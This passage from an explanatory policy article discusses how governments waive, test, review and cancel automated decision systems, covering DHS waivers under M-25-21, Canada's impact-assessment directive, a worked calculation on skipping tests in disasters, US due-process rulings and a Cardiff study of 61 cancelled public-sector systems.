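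According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer must document the reasons for a waiver, which must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. M-25-21 is a government-wide policy, so its annual check and public summary should still apply when DHS waives one of the seven practices. Bowman's objection is stronger for bans that exist only in the DHS directive, such as the ban on staff relying solely on AI to arrest someone or deny a benefit.

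M-25-21 and the directive also encourage agencies to share models. Sharing saves money and could let outsiders inspect the code, but Bowman warned that one office could end up using a model that another had built and reviewed for a different mission.

### Canada's duty to test and publish

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, a federal department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it launches a system that makes or supports decisions about people. The answers place the system in one of four impact levels, and the duties increase with the level.

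The department must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor results afterwards and check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department needs a backup plan in case the system becomes unavailable. The department could also use this plan if it had to switch off a stale model.

The main weakness is that departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so a department that underestimates the harm can give itself lighter duties. Publishing the answers at least lets outsiders challenge them. The directive does not bind provinces or city police forces.

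### When skipping a test saves lives

The case for exceptions is strongest when people will die while an agency waits. After an earthquake, a damage map that arrives within an hour can direct rescuers to people under rubble, but one that arrives a month later is useless to them. The argument against exceptions is that old test results are least reliable in a crisis, so that is the worst time to skip a new test.

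An invented example shows when each side is right. A rescue service could start using a model now or test it for five days first. If the model works in the new conditions, it saves four lives a day compared with the current procedure. If it doesn't, it costs six lives a day by sending crews to the wrong places. With p as the probability that the model works, the expected number of lives saved by using it during those five days is

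$$5\,[4p - 6(1-p)] = 50p - 30$$

Starting now makes sense only if p is above 60 per cent. If the service is 90 per cent sure of the model, it can expect to save 15 lives. If the earthquake has made conditions so unfamiliar that the service is only 50 per cent sure, it can expect to lose five. The threshold stays at 60 per cent in a bigger disaster if the possible gain and harm grow in proportion.

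Quick feedback lowers the threshold. Suppose rescuers can tell after one day whether the model works and stop using it if it doesn't. A good model still saves 20 lives over five days, but a bad one now loses only six. Starting at once is worthwhile if p is above 23 per cent. An exception is therefore much easier to justify for a damage map that rescuers can check that day than for a two-year crime forecast like HART's. It is also easier to justify when the existing procedure is poor, because a new system then has more room to improve on it.

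### Expiry dates, later review and notice

An expiry date prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent through neglect. Article 46 authorisations last only for a limited period. Kraus reports that OMB's later memo on buying language models, M-26-04, lapses after two years, while M-25-21 requires an annual check of each waiver. Both approaches force a review, but the reviewer also needs new evidence. If Durham had received a six-month exception for HART, the renewal decision would have come 18 months before the full outcome of even the first forecast was known. A regulator could get evidence sooner by requiring the agency, as a condition of the exception, to investigate a random sample of cases or count early outcomes.

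Reviewing a model after it is used lets an agency act immediately, but this works best when the agency can reverse its mistakes. It can restore a wrongly stopped payment, though the family may already have missed its rent. An agency cannot undo the weeks someone spent in jail because of a wrong score, so it should have to show that a model works in current conditions before using it for detention decisions.

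Notice before a payment stops gives honest people time to correct a mistake, as California's legislative advisers suggested after the 2020 suspensions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. A year later, it ruled that California could not suspend unemployment benefits just because an employer had appealed an initial finding that the worker was eligible.

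In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. It considered the risk fairly low because disability decisions usually rest on doctors' reports. A stale fraud model raises that risk, which strengthens the case for notice. A wave of fraud also strengthens the government's interest, but a short deadline and a quick identity check would limit the burden of giving notice.

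Agencies could also publish their reasons when they suspend a model. M-25-21 requires them to publish reasons for a waiver but not for a suspension. After the April 2026 deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact systems or moved them back to an earlier stage of development. If an inventory marks a system only as "retired", another agency cannot tell whether it was inaccurate, illegal or too expensive. Agencies worried about helping fraudsters can keep a model's rules secret and still disclose that it flagged too many honest people.

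### Why agencies cancelled 61 systems

Without such notices, researchers have to piece together why a system was paused or cancelled. Redden, Brand, Sander and Warne (2022) did this in *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems*, a study by the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University and the charitable foundation Carnegie UK. They found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The most common reason was that the agency itself doubted the system was effective. Protests, critical press reports and legal action were also common, and many systems had several of these problems.

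A risk model may seem ineffective because its training data are stale, but also because records are missing, the design is poor or staff ignore its output. In 2017 Illinois stopped using a model that scored children for their risk of serious harm. The Chicago Tribune reported that the model had given more than 4,000 children a probability of death or serious injury of at least 90 per cent, yet had failed to flag some children who later died. Those probabilities were far too high, but that alone does not show whether old training data caused the error.

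The study includes only systems that agencies stopped, so it cannot show how often they keep using ineffective ones. The reasons agencies give may also be incomplete, as campaigners suspected when Los Angeles dropped PredPol.

A court can stop a system without deciding whether it is accurate. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ended the Dutch government's use of SyRI, which combined personal data from different agencies to find possible welfare fraud. The judges ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, so retraining the system on newer records would not have made it legal. They ruled this way partly because the government had kept the risk model secret and people could not check how it used their data.
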